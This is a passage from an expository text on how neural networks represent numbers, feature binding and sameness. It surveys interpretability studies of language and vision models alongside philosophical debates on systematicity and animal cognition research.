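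With three numbers, the model seems to extend the method. At the second and third numbers, it computes whether the current number is the largest so far and stores each result along a direction at that position. An attention head at the last token then combines these results. The evidence is weaker here, because patches for the first two numbers mostly shifted the scores of possible answers without changing the model's answer, and Hindupur and colleagues leave part of the mechanism unexplained.

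They also claim only that intervening on these directions is enough to change the answer. Removing the directions might have no effect if the model has another way to compare numbers.

### A curve can be present without being used

Qwen's states for numbers lie along a curve, and a researcher could describe its shape in detail without learning how the model compares two numbers. Mallory distinguishes how many dimensions a vehicle can vary along from how many the network's operations are sensitive to. In Qwen, the states for one number vary in several dimensions, but a single dimension is enough to control the comparison. By his standard, the other dimensions represent no relation between numbers in this task, though they may in another.

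The comparison with addition suggests that use of the geometry depends on the task, but the experiments used different models. Kantamneni and Tegmark provide better evidence from GPT-J alone. They tested their formula on five more tasks, and it had some effect on all of them. But for dividing by 5 and discarding the remainder, multiplying by 1.5, and solving $x - a = 0$, it did worse than the nine dimensions of greatest variance. The model may therefore use other structure in its states for those tasks.

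How the model uses the geometry may also vary between inputs within one task. Hindupur and colleagues patched only pairs of numbers that had different first digits and were more than 10 apart. Qwen also answers correctly for pairs such as 47 and 48, but the patching did not test how. Gurnee and colleagues' point about resolution applies here, because neighbouring numbers lie close together along a single direction, especially if the spacing shrinks as the numbers grow. The model might use more of the curve for such pairs. An experiment on close pairs with the same first digit could test this if it scored the second digit of the answer.

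## Which feature belongs to which object

Qwen can compare 60 with 10 because its state represents the two sizes along separate directions. If the model added both sizes along one direction, the pairs (60, 10) and (10, 60) would give the same total, and no later layer could recover the order of the numbers from it. A picture with two objects raises the same problem for colours and shapes.

Suppose a layer has four units, for red, blue, square and circle, and each unit counts the objects that have its feature:

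| Picture | Square | Circle | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Blue square, red circle | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

A probe could read from this layer that the picture contains something red, something blue, a square and a circle, but no probe, however powerful, could tell which of the two pictures the network was given.

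Spreading the features over several units does not help by itself. In the invented two-unit layer from earlier sections, the red square has the vector (3, 1) and the blue circle has (4, 6), while the blue square has (1, 3) and the red circle has (6, 4). Both pairs add to (7, 7). The sums match whenever each object's vector is a colour vector plus a shape vector and the network adds the objects' vectors together. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck perched on a capybara, which would have the same sum as a capybara perched on a duck.

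The injectivity theorem implies that a language model's whole state almost surely differs between two such descriptions. Binding also requires the state to store the combination in a form that lets later layers recover which colour goes with which shape.

A network could have a separate unit for every combination, such as "red square". Four units would be enough here, but 10 colours, 10 shapes and 10 sizes would need 1,000. The units for "red square" and "red circle" would have nothing in common, so learning to respond to red squares would not help the network respond to red circles.

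### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to neural networks concerns this lack of common parts. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that *a* is on *b* can also think that *b* is on *a*. This is the *systematicity* of thought.
2. The connection is too widespread to be a coincidence, so it needs an explanation.
3. If the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, anyone who has the parts and can arrange them can have both thoughts.
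4. If the thoughts have no parts, there is no reason to expect the two abilities to go together. Someone who memorised a phrase book could learn one sentence without the other.
5. Thoughts therefore have parts.
6. The states of a neural network do not have parts in this sense.
7. The mind is therefore not a neural network, unless the network implements a system of symbols.

Fodor and Pylyshyn expected animals to be systematic too. They were prepared to bet that an animal that can learn to choose a picture in which a square is larger than a triangle can also learn to choose one in which a triangle is larger than a square.

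A network could have units for roles, such as "John as agent" and "Mary as patient". These units distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", but they fail when a sentence describes two events. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has the same agents, patients and verbs as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", so both sentences would switch on the same units.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies to the argument. David Chalmers objected that it proves too much, since the brain is a neural network and people do think systematically. The exception in step 7 answers this objection, but it implies that step 6 is false of some networks. Kent Johnson argued that careful definitions of systematicity make the claim in step 1 either trivial or false.

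McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presents the systematicity challenge as a dilemma for anyone who wants networks to replace symbols in a theory of the mind. If networks cannot explain systematicity, the theory is inadequate. If they explain it by implementing a language of thought, a system of sentence-like mental symbols, the theory is not an alternative to that language. The dilemma matters less for whether a network represents binding, that is, which feature goes with which object, because a network that implements symbols would represent it.

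### Multiplying instead of adding

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) developed a way to give network states something like parts. The work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. His method combines two vectors into their *tensor product*, which contains every product of a number from one vector and a number from the other.

Let red be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1), and let square be (1, 0) and circle (0, 1). If the rows correspond to the colour vector and the columns to the shape vector, the red square and the blue circle give

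$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

while the blue square and the red circle give

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The sums now differ. A network can find the shape of the red object by multiplying the vector for red by the matrix, which picks out the top row. The result is (1, 0), a square, for the first picture and (0, 1), a circle, for the second.

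With these simple vectors, each of the four numbers is just a unit for one combination. The advantage appears when a feature is spread over several units. Let red be (0.6, 0.8) and blue (0.8, −0.6), which are still at right angles. The picture of a red square and a blue circle becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying the vector for red by this matrix again gives (1, 0), a square. No unit is reserved for red squares, because a blue square would use the same two units with different values. Similar colours also give similar products. If the vectors for red, orange and square have length 1, and the dot product of red and orange is 0.9, then the dot product of "red square" and "orange square" is 0.9 too.

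The method also captures order. If $a$ and $b$ are the vectors for two objects, $ab^{\top}$ can stand for "*a* is on *b*" and $ba^{\top}$ for "*b* is on *a*". The same operation produces both, which is the kind of explanation that step 3 of the argument requires.

The main drawback of tensor products is their size. The product of two vectors with 1,000 numbers each has a million numbers, and the product of three has a billion. Wattenberg and Viégas describe much of the later research as a search for ways to compress the product into a vector of the original size, from which a network can approximately recover the parts.

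Philosophers disagree about whether a tensor product has parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim van Gelder proposed an influential standard under which having a sentence-like representation must involve having its parts, as writing "John loves Mary" involves writing "John". The matrix above does not contain the vector for red in this way, but a network can still use that vector to find the red object's shape. Whether the parts are written out matters less for binding than what a network can recover, because the use condition concerns what later layers do with a state.

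### Permitting systematicity without guaranteeing it

Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that networks can be systematic but do not have to be. Someone could train a network to recognise "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Any systematicity would then be an accident of training, whereas Fodor and McLaughlin wanted an explanation that made it a matter of natural law.

Nothing forces a network to learn tensor products. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that several philosophers, including Kenneth Aizawa and Robert Matthews, made the same objection to symbolic systems. A programmer can write rules that accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John", so using symbols does not guarantee systematicity either. Guaranteeing it requires further assumptions about how either kind of system processes sentences.

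Whether a particular network is systematic is a question for experiments. Robert Hadley distinguished three grades of success:

- The network recognises a new sequence of familiar words, such as "Mary loves John".
- It recognises that sentence even if "Mary" was never the subject of a sentence in training. Hadley called this *strong systematicity*.
- It also processes the meaning of the new sentence correctly.

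Early networks clearly achieved only the weakest grade. *Systematicity* compared simulations with data from people and found that two widely used kinds of network generalised less than people, while networks based on tensors overcame this limitation. In 2018, Loula, Baroni and Lake trained recurrent networks to interpret commands in a small artificial language. The networks correctly interpreted "jump around right", which was missing from their training data, but did very badly on commands that were longer or shorter than those in training.

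Evidence that trained networks use tensor products is mixed. Wattenberg and Viégas cite McCoy and colleagues (2018), who found signs of them in recurrent networks. They also cite Lewis and colleagues (2022), who looked for such mechanisms in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and got largely negative results. Networks may have other ways to bind features to objects.

### Transforming one vector before adding

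A network can keep track of order without multiplying two vectors together. In *additive matrix binding*, it transforms each vector with its own fixed matrix and adds the results:

$$r = Ax + By.$$

Let $x$ be the square's vector and $y$ the circle's, with the four units in the order red, blue, square, circle. Let $A$ leave a vector unchanged and $B$ double it. The red square and blue circle then give (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 2, 0, 2) = (1, 2, 1, 2), and the blue square and red circle give (0, 1, 1, 0) + (2, 0, 0, 2) = (2, 1, 1, 2). In each sum, a colour and a shape with the same number belong to the same object.

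Here, a colour is paired with a shape only by being in the same slot, $x$ or $y$. If the network put the circle in $x$ and the square in $y$, the red square and blue circle would give (2, 1, 2, 1) instead of (1, 2, 1, 2). A later layer would have to treat these two vectors as equivalent when only the pairing of colour and shape mattered. The tensor product avoids this because its sum is the same whichever order the objects are in.

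The example used doubling to keep the numbers whole, but Wattenberg and Viégas consider matrices that turn the vectors in different directions. In a high-dimensional space, two random rotations will usually send the vector for red, $v$, to nearly perpendicular directions, $Av$ and $Bv$. The dot product of $r$ with $Av$ then indicates whether the object in $x$ is red, and the dot product with $Bv$ does the same for $y$. Because the features now need twice as many directions, each dot product picks up more interference from the other features, which limits how many objects the network can store.

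Attention heads do something similar when they add transformed vectors from other tokens to the current token's stream. Wattenberg and Viégas call the parallel suggestive but inexact, because a head's matrix can carry only a small part of a vector, and different heads don't necessarily write in nearly perpendicular directions.

The same method can encode a tree. If a parent's vector is $M_1c_1 + M_2c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the vectors of its left and right children, applying this rule at each level gives every position its own product of matrices. For example, the left child of the root's right child is multiplied by $M_2M_1$, while the right child of the root's left child is multiplied by $M_1M_2$, which is generally a different matrix.

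### Identifiers that two tokens share

In a language model, the items to bind are often at different tokens. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used prompts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model adds a tag, called a *binding ID*, to the internal state for each name and country. Alice and France get the tag for the first pair, while Bob and Thailand get the tag for the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag corresponds to Bob's.

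The state at the name $e$ in pair $k$ is $f_E(e) + b_E(k)$, and the state at the country $a$ in the same pair is $f_A(a) + b_A(k)$. The $f$ terms represent the name or the country, and the $b$ terms are the tags. The two tags for a pair can be different vectors, as long as the model can match them.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30b. They averaged the states of countries in the second pair over 500 samples and subtracted the average for countries in the first. Averaging removes most of what is specific to particular countries, which leaves the difference between the two tags. They then added this difference to the state for the first country and subtracted it from the state for the second, which should exchange the tags and leave the countries alone. They did the same for names. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original pairs:

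| Change to the states | Question about the first name | Question about the second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Exchange both, using random vectors of the same size | 97% | 100% |

The scores near zero are strong evidence because the scoring compared only the two countries in the prompt, so a model that was merely disrupted would have scored about 50%. A score near zero means the model consistently chose the other country. Exchanging both sets of tags restored the original answers, as expected if only the match between tags matters.

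This is a clear case of induced misrepresentation. After one swap, the model's state still stands for Alice, Bob, France and Thailand, but it pairs Alice with Thailand. The network also uses a structural correspondence. Where Alice lives is encoded in the match between her tag and a country's tag, not in either tag alone. Mallory requires an operation that acts on such a relation. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that attention heads compare the tags, but did not identify the heads.

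The tags need not be a fixed set of labels, but the model must be able to distinguish them. Feng and Steinhardt took prompts with two pairs and replaced the tags with mixtures of tags. Many mixtures worked as well as the originals. Accuracy was high when the new tags for the two pairs were far apart and fell towards 50% when they were close together.

The tags also carry over between tasks. With three pairs of names and countries, removing the tags reduced accuracy to roughly the 33% expected from guessing. Adding tags from the same task raised it to 88%, tags from a task about coloured shapes raised it to 71%, and tags from a task with short biographies raised it to only 47%. The model seems to use much the same tags to bind a colour to a shape as to bind a person to a country, but they are not fully interchangeable.

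The interventions worked better in larger models of the Pythia and LLaMA families. However, models used a different mechanism, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding, on one question-answering task. The result with two pairs of names and countries therefore does not establish how a model binds in general.

### Distances between words in a sentence

A network can also encode a relation in how the states of two tokens differ. Wattenberg and Viégas describe *linear relational embedding*, in which two tokens with states $t_i$ and $t_j$ stand in a relation when $t_i \approx At_j + b$. The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every pair in that relation, and a researcher can detect the relation only by examining both positions together.

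John Hewitt and Christopher Manning found an example in 2019 with a *structural probe* for grammar. Linguists describe a sentence as a tree in which each word depends on another. In "The girl who fed the dogs slept", "girl" depends on "slept", "fed" depends on "girl", and "dogs" depends on "fed". The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links between them. "Girl" and "slept" are one link apart despite the four words between them, while the neighbouring words "dogs" and "slept" are three links apart.

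The structural probe learns a single matrix $M$ for a network such that, for any two words in a sentence,

$$\lVert Mt_i - Mt_j\rVert^2 \approx d(w_i, w_j),$$

where $d$ is the distance in the tree. For BERT, this worked well on the states in a middle layer.

Squaring the distance between two words gives the number of links between them if every link in the tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others. For example, "slept" could be at (0, 0, 0), "girl" at (1, 0, 0), "fed" at (1, 1, 0) and "dogs" at (1, 1, 1). The straight-line distance from "slept" to "dogs" is √3, so its square is 3, the number of links.

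These distances show which words belong together, such as an adjective and its noun, but not what role each word plays. In both "girls fed dogs" and "dogs fed girls", each noun is one link from the verb and two links from the other noun. A network that encoded only these distances could not distinguish the two sentences. Chi, Hewitt and Manning proposed in 2020 that the difference $Mt_i - Mt_j$ also encodes the kind of link, for example between a verb and its subject. The two sentences would then have different representations, because the direction from "fed" to "girls" would depend on whether "girls" is the subject or the object.

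As with other probes, Hewitt and Manning's result does not show that BERT itself relies on these distances.

### Retrieving an item from a longer list

A model with only two or three pairs to track could get by with "first", "second" and "third". Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined what happens with up to 20. They tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and tested two of the models on all ten of their tasks. They distinguish three ways to answer a question such as "What does Ann love?":

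- The *positional* mechanism works out that Ann is in the second group, for example, and retrieves the food from the second group.
- The *lexical* mechanism uses the word "Ann" itself to find the food that goes with it.
- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer that came from the food and leads back to it.

All three normally give the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts that separate them. The base prompt might contain "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and ask what Tim loves. The source prompt contains "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the state at the last token of the source into the run on the base. The answer then depends on what the copied state carries:

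| What the copied state carries | Answer in the base run |
|---|---|
| "The second group" | jam |
| "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing relevant to retrieval | tea |

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when the copied position was at the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers in Gemma-2-2b. Many of the other answers came from groups near the copied position, so the model seemed to represent the group's position only approximately. As the researchers increased the number of groups from 3 to 20, the positional mechanism grew weaker in the middle and the model relied more on the other two mechanisms.

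Whether the lexical or the reflexive mechanism takes over depends on where the answer is in its group. If the answer comes last, as "tea" does in "Tim loves tea", the model mainly uses the lexical mechanism. Attention can draw on earlier words, so the state at "tea" can include information about "Tim". If the question is "Who loves tea?", the answer comes first, and the state at "Tim" cannot include information about later words. The model then uses the reflexive mechanism. A pointer to "Tim" passes to "tea" in the statement, then to "tea" in the question, and finally to the last token, where the model uses it to retrieve "Tim".

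The model may also have answered "pie" in the table because the researchers copied the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. To check this, they changed the source so that its answer was a word missing from the base, such as "cod". When they copied the state from the same layer, the model did not answer "cod", which would be expected if the state held a pointer with nothing to point to. When they copied it from the next layer, the model did answer "cod", so it could give an answer that its prompt did not contain.

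Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly the patched model would favour each group. Their formula gives group $i$ the score

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R].$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms favour. The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, with a width $\sigma$ that depends on the position. Each of the other two terms raises the score of a single group by an amount that also depends on that group's position.

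They fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2b's answers on one task and tested it on combinations of positions they had set aside. On a scale where 1 means the predicted and actual probabilities are identical, the formula scored about 0.95. A version with only the positional mechanism, treated as exact, scored 0.44. This is worse than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability, because that version gives high probability to the wrong group. A version with all three mechanisms but a sharp positional peak scored about 0.85, so the spread around the position matters too.

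These experiments measure which mechanism determines the model's answer when the mechanisms conflict. In ordinary prompts they agree, and when the researchers made the positional mechanism and one of the others point to the same answer, the model consistently gave that answer. The weak positional signal in the middle of a list therefore does not mean that the model usually gets those items wrong.

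However, a model might match features to the wrong objects more often in long texts. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism weakened. The positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest this could help explain why language models tend to miss information in the middle of long prompts.

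The results could be reconciled with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that the binding IDs worked almost independently of position if a tag records a group's place in the order, such as "second". The positional mechanism concerns that place, whereas Feng and Steinhardt changed how far apart the model treated tokens as being and left their tags as they were. With only two or three pairs, the places would also be easy to distinguish, so the weakness in the middle would not appear.

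### What a list of features leaves out

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to break a network's states into a list of directions and then work out which feature each direction stands for. For a picture of coloured shapes, such a list can include red, blue, square and circle without showing which colour goes with which shape. Wattenberg and Viégas argue that binding features to objects could also distort the list itself, though they describe their arguments as conjectural and often base them on idealised networks.

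Additive binding could lead a sparse autoencoder to find duplicate directions for the same feature. Suppose a layer's states have the form $x + Ay$, where $x$ and $y$ each combine a few of the same 1,000 features. The autoencoder would probably find about 2,000 directions, two for each feature, one for when it occurs in $x$ and one for when it occurs in $y$. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates *echo vectors*.

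They show how an echo could mislead someone trying to make a model less toxic. Imagine a layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token's state to each token:

$$t_i' = t_i + At_{i-1}.$$

If $v$ is the direction for toxicity, a toxic word's own state contains $v$ and the next word's state contains $Av$. A researcher who trains a probe on the state of a harmless last word that follows a toxic one may find only $Av$. Subtracting $Av$ from every state would remove the information about the previous word's toxicity but leave $v$ in the toxic word's own state. If the model relied mainly on $v$, the probe's direction would predict toxic text well, but subtracting it would do little to prevent that text. This is one possible reason accurate probes do not always find directions that control behaviour.

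The two toxicity directions represent different features of the input. One represents that the current word is toxic, and the other that the previous word is. Merging them would discard the information about which word is toxic, so a better approach is to find the matrix $A$ that maps each direction to its echo. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that if one matrix matched up many apparent duplicates, this would be strong evidence for additive binding and would also help organise the list.

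Tensor products would cause a larger increase, because 1,000 features for each of two objects give a million possible products, each with its own direction. A sparse autoencoder might find only the common combinations. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", where each feature might be common enough to find but the combination too rare. They also point out that a list of features from one language model had separate entries for prepositions in scientific texts and in texts about poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. Products of features would look like this, but a model could also have learned such specific features without multiplying anything.

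A sparse autoencoder's list of features might not include binding IDs. Wattenberg and Viégas note that the tags only have to differ from one another within a text, so they could be almost random from one text to the next. A sparse autoencoder finds directions that recur across texts, so it would miss such tags. Feng and Steinhardt's tags were more regular, since averaging over many prompts recovered them. But even if the list included a direction for "second pair", a researcher would still have to compare the states at the two tokens to learn that Bob and Thailand shared that tag in a particular prompt.

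Wattenberg and Viégas propose applying sparse autoencoders to the differences between tokens' states as well as to the states themselves. Chi and colleagues' work on grammar suggests that the difference between an adjective's state and its noun's has a consistent direction. If so, the features an autoencoder finds could include one for "modifies".

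## Representing sameness and difference

A network can bind red to a square and blue to a circle without representing that the two objects differ. To represent that, it has to discriminate the objects, because it cannot detect a difference between objects that produce the same state. It also needs a state for the relation of difference itself, which it would enter both for a red square beside a blue circle and for a green star beside a yellow cross. Williamson's account of discrimination combines these two requirements, since it requires knowing that two things are distinct, but a network can discriminate two objects without representing that they differ.

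Tests of sameness measure three different abilities:

- The system gives one output for equal pairs and another for unequal pairs.
- It does this even for objects that its training did not include.
- It matches one pair to another by relation alone, which psychologists call *relational match-to-sample*. Given two identical circles, for example, it has to choose two identical stars over a square and a cross.

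### Why the objects must be new

A look-up table could provide the first ability. For $n$ objects it needs $n^2$ entries, one for every ordered pair, so 256 objects would take 65,536. A shorter table could list only the 256 equal pairs, with the system outputting "different" for any pair not listed. This would be correct for every unequal pair of familiar objects, including pairs that never occurred in training. Tests on new combinations of familiar objects would therefore not reveal that the system relies on such a table, but a test on two copies of a new object would, because the system would wrongly output "different".

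Animals can also memorise the answers to a matching task. In a common experiment, a pigeon sees a sample picture between two others and has to peck the one that matches it. With two pictures, A and B, there are only four arrangements: AAB, BBA, ABB and BAA. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* points out that an animal could learn which side to peck for each arrangement without comparing the pictures.

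Tests of sameness also need new objects that are different enough from the old ones. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* describes pigeons that learned to match colours such as red and green and then did fairly well with blue and yellow, but they may have treated the new colours as versions of the old ones. Transfer from shapes to colours was more convincing.

A very small network can compare objects it has never processed. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, built one by hand with four hidden units. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the sums of the numbers in the two objects' vectors. The network computes

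$$f = |s_1 + s_2| - \rho\,|s_1 - s_2|$$

and answers "same" if $f$ is positive. For two copies of any object, the second term is zero, so the answer is almost always right. For two different objects drawn at random, it is right with probability $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\rho$, which is 50% for $\rho = 1$, 94% for $\rho = 10$ and 99.4% for $\rho = 100$.

The errors come from poor discrimination. In the invented layer from earlier sections, the red square is (3, 1) and the blue square is (1, 3). Both sum to 4, so the network would classify them as the same for any $\rho$. The red circle, (6, 4), sums to 10. With $\rho = 10$, comparing it with the red square gives 14 − 60 = −46, so the network outputs "different".

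Tong and Pehlevan found that networks reach a similar solution if training changes their internal states a lot. These networks generalised to new objects after training on relatively few objects. Networks whose states stayed close to their random starting point needed to train on many more, and the number grew with the length of the vectors.

### Sameness or variety

Pigeons can judge whether images are the same or different even when the images are new to them. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes an experiment in which Katz and Wright showed pigeons two photographs in turn and rewarded them for pecking the second photograph if it matched the first, or a white square if it did not. The birds did very well with new photographs. Wasserman and colleagues used grids of icons that were either all alike or all different, and the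 pigeons again transferred what they had learned to new icons.

The birds may instead be responding to how varied a grid is, which can be measured by its entropy. A grid of 16 identical icons has an entropy of 0 bits, and a grid of 16 different ones has 4 bits. With two icons, the difference is only 1 bit. Zhu, Hochmann and colleagues report in *Representations of Entropy and of the Relations Same and Different* that animals from pigeons to primates can match 16-item displays by relation but typically fail with two items, and that training on the larger displays does not help them with the smaller ones. Three- and four-year-old children showed the same pattern. Baboons performed worse as the number of icons fell, and were at chance with two.

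Some psychologists conclude that animals cannot represent sameness and difference at all. In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that human and nonhuman minds differ profoundly in their capacity for this kind of relational thought. But *Sameness Versus Difference From Physical Similarity to Analogy* reports that chimpanzees taught words for "same" and "different" can match relations and complete analogies. The variety account also explains the grid results better than it explains Katz and Wright's experiment, in which the pigeons compared only two photographs. It seems more plausible as an explanation of particular results than as a general account of what animals can do.

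The same doubt applies to networks. A network could learn to count the colours in a picture and answer "same" whenever there is only one. This method would also work for colours absent from its training, so even perfect accuracy on them would not show that the network compares objects.

### Two stages in vision transformers

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) looked inside vision transformers that perform both kinds of task. These networks cut a picture into square patches and process each patch as a token. Each object in the pictures had one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, giving 256 possible objects. The colours were noisy, so two red objects never had exactly the same pixels.

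In the discrimination task, the network had to answer "same" if two objects matched in both colour and shape, and "different" otherwise. In the matching task, each picture contained two pairs, and the correct answer was "same" if both pairs were equal or both were unequal.

Lepori and colleagues compared five kinds of pretraining with none at all, and then trained each network further on 6,400 pictures for each task. CLIP had learned to match pictures with captions, and the ImageNet model had learned to classify pictures. DINO, DINOv2 and MAE had learned from pictures without labels. The table shows accuracy on new pictures of the familiar objects, and on realistic computer-generated scenes that the networks had not trained on:

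| Pretraining | Pictures in pretraining | Discrimination | Discrimination in realistic scenes | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 99.3% | 93.9% | 98.3% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 99.5% | 48.0% | 98.2% |
| ImageNet | 14.2 million | 97.5% | 53.0% | 89.3% |
| DINO | 1.28 million | 95.6% | 50.9% | 87.7% |
| MAE | 1.28 million | 98.0% | 52.4% | 93.4% |
| None | none | 80.5% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

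A version of CLIP with larger patches also did well on simple objects with entirely new shapes and colours, scoring 95.8% for discrimination and 90.5% for matching. Guessing would score 50%.

CLIP and DINOv2 were almost equally accurate on the familiar objects, but CLIP did better on the realistic scenes, where DINOv2 failed. These scenes showed objects from different angles and sometimes partly hidden, so recognising two copies of one object required perceptual constancy. DINOv2 may have been able to compare objects but unable to recognise that two views showed the same one, so its failure does not show that it had only memorised objects.

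In the first six layers of CLIP, attention heads mostly moved information between patches of the same object, which Lepori and colleagues call the *perceptual stage*. The heads in later layers switched abruptly to moving information between objects, which they call the *relational stage*. In the matching task, attention within each pair peaked before attention between the pairs, which is consistent with the network first classifying each pair and then comparing the results.

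DINOv2 and the ImageNet model also had two stages, though less clearly, while DINO and MAE did not. MAE still scored higher than the ImageNet model on matching, so a network can do well on familiar objects without the two stages.

### Changing one object's colour

To find out what the perceptual stage produces, Lepori and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for separate parts of an object's state that carried its colour and its shape. Suppose the base picture shows an orange cross and a brown cross. The researchers would take the colour of a brown object from another picture and insert it into the state for the orange cross. If the network compares colours, its answer should change from "different" to "same". The correct answer for the other picture is also "different", so copying that answer over would not produce the change.

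These swaps worked well in the early layers of CLIP and DINOv2, but their success rate fell to chance or below from about layer 5 of CLIP, presumably because the comparison had already used the colours and shapes. As a control, inserting information from the wrong object in the other picture did not reliably change the answer. The networks therefore use separate information about each object's colour and shape.

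The researchers then tested whether the comparison would work on colours and shapes that no object had. They replaced the colour part of both objects' states with the same artificial vector, which should make the network treat the colours as equal. This worked best when the vector was the sum of two real vectors, and less well when it was their average. It had little success when they sampled each number in the vector separately from the range found in real states, and none when they used random numbers.

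Lepori and colleagues conclude that the comparison is "somewhat abstract". The sums show that the comparison does not depend on memorising individual objects. The failure with random numbers is harder to interpret, because the network does not normally have such states. Similarly, a person who failed to compare two patterns of static might still have a general idea of sameness.

### States for "same" and "different"

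The matching task provides the best evidence that a network state represents the relation itself. In the discrimination task, a state that occurs with equal pairs might only represent the network's answer. In the matching task, two unequal pairs also require the answer "same", so a state that represents whether one pair is equal cannot be the final answer.

Lepori and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the two objects in each pair were the same, using the network's states at that pair. In CLIP, the probes became almost perfect at around layer 5. The researchers then added the probe's direction for "different" to the states of a pair whose objects were the same. At layer 5, this reliably made the network answer as if the objects were different. Adding the direction for "same" to such a pair had almost no effect.

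A single direction worked for pairs of many colours and shapes, so it represents something they have in common. In later layers, the probes remained accurate but the intervention stopped working. This is another case where a researcher can read information that the network may no longer use at that point. The intervention also worked in DINOv2, but much less well in DINO, MAE and the ImageNet model, although all three had learned the matching task fairly well. Good performance on relational match-to-sample therefore does not show that a network has a single state for sameness.

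### When either stage is missing

A network might be able to compare objects but still fail to generalise because it cannot separate colour from shape, or it might represent objects well but never learn to compare them. Lepori and colleagues tested this on networks without pretraining. They trained them on only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour and tested them on the others.

Researchers added two goals to training, separately and together. One rewarded the network for storing colour and shape in separate parts of its state, and the other for directing attention first within objects and then between them. On discrimination, accuracy on new combinations rose from 76.0% to 86.1% with the first goal and to 92.3% with the second. On matching, neither goal alone raised it above 54.1%, but both together raised it to 77.4%. Accuracy on familiar combinations was higher, at 94.1%, so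 even with both goals the network had not learned a fully general rule.

Of the six kinds of network, those in which colour and shape were easier to swap separately tended to generalise better. Six networks are too few to show that separation causes generalisation, and they differed greatly in how much pretraining they had. Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) report a related result in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*. In four network designs, including a vision transformer, the arrangement of internal states predicted how well a network generalised relations such as constant colour.

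Later work suggests that the training method matters a great deal. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (Gupta, Rane and colleagues, 2025) studied convolutional networks, an older design that applies the same small filters across a whole picture. After ordinary training on ten types of shape, the networks mostly scored near chance. The researchers then used the same data for *meta-learning*, which looks for starting weights from which a network can learn each type from a few examples. A network with six convolutional layers scored about 95% or more on most types left out of training, but did worse on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. This shows that the convolutional design had not prevented generalisation. The study tested only behaviour, so it does not establish whether these networks have an internal state for sameness like CLIP's.

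### Rules such as ABA and ABB

Sameness can also define a rule. "Cat dog cat" follows the pattern ABA, and "cat dog dog" follows ABB. Any words can fill these patterns, so a system has to detect which item repeats which. Researchers had earlier used such patterns to test whether seven-month-old infants learn abstract rules.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B, an open language model from Meta, two complete examples of one pattern and the first two items of a third. The items were randomly chosen tokens. The model completed the pattern correctly 95% of the time, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to three kinds of attention head:

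1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, compare the last item of each example with the earlier ones. They output whether it plays the role of A or B, largely independently of which token it is.
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, use the roles in the complete examples to predict the role of the missing item.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, find the token that has this role in the incomplete example and copy it to the output.

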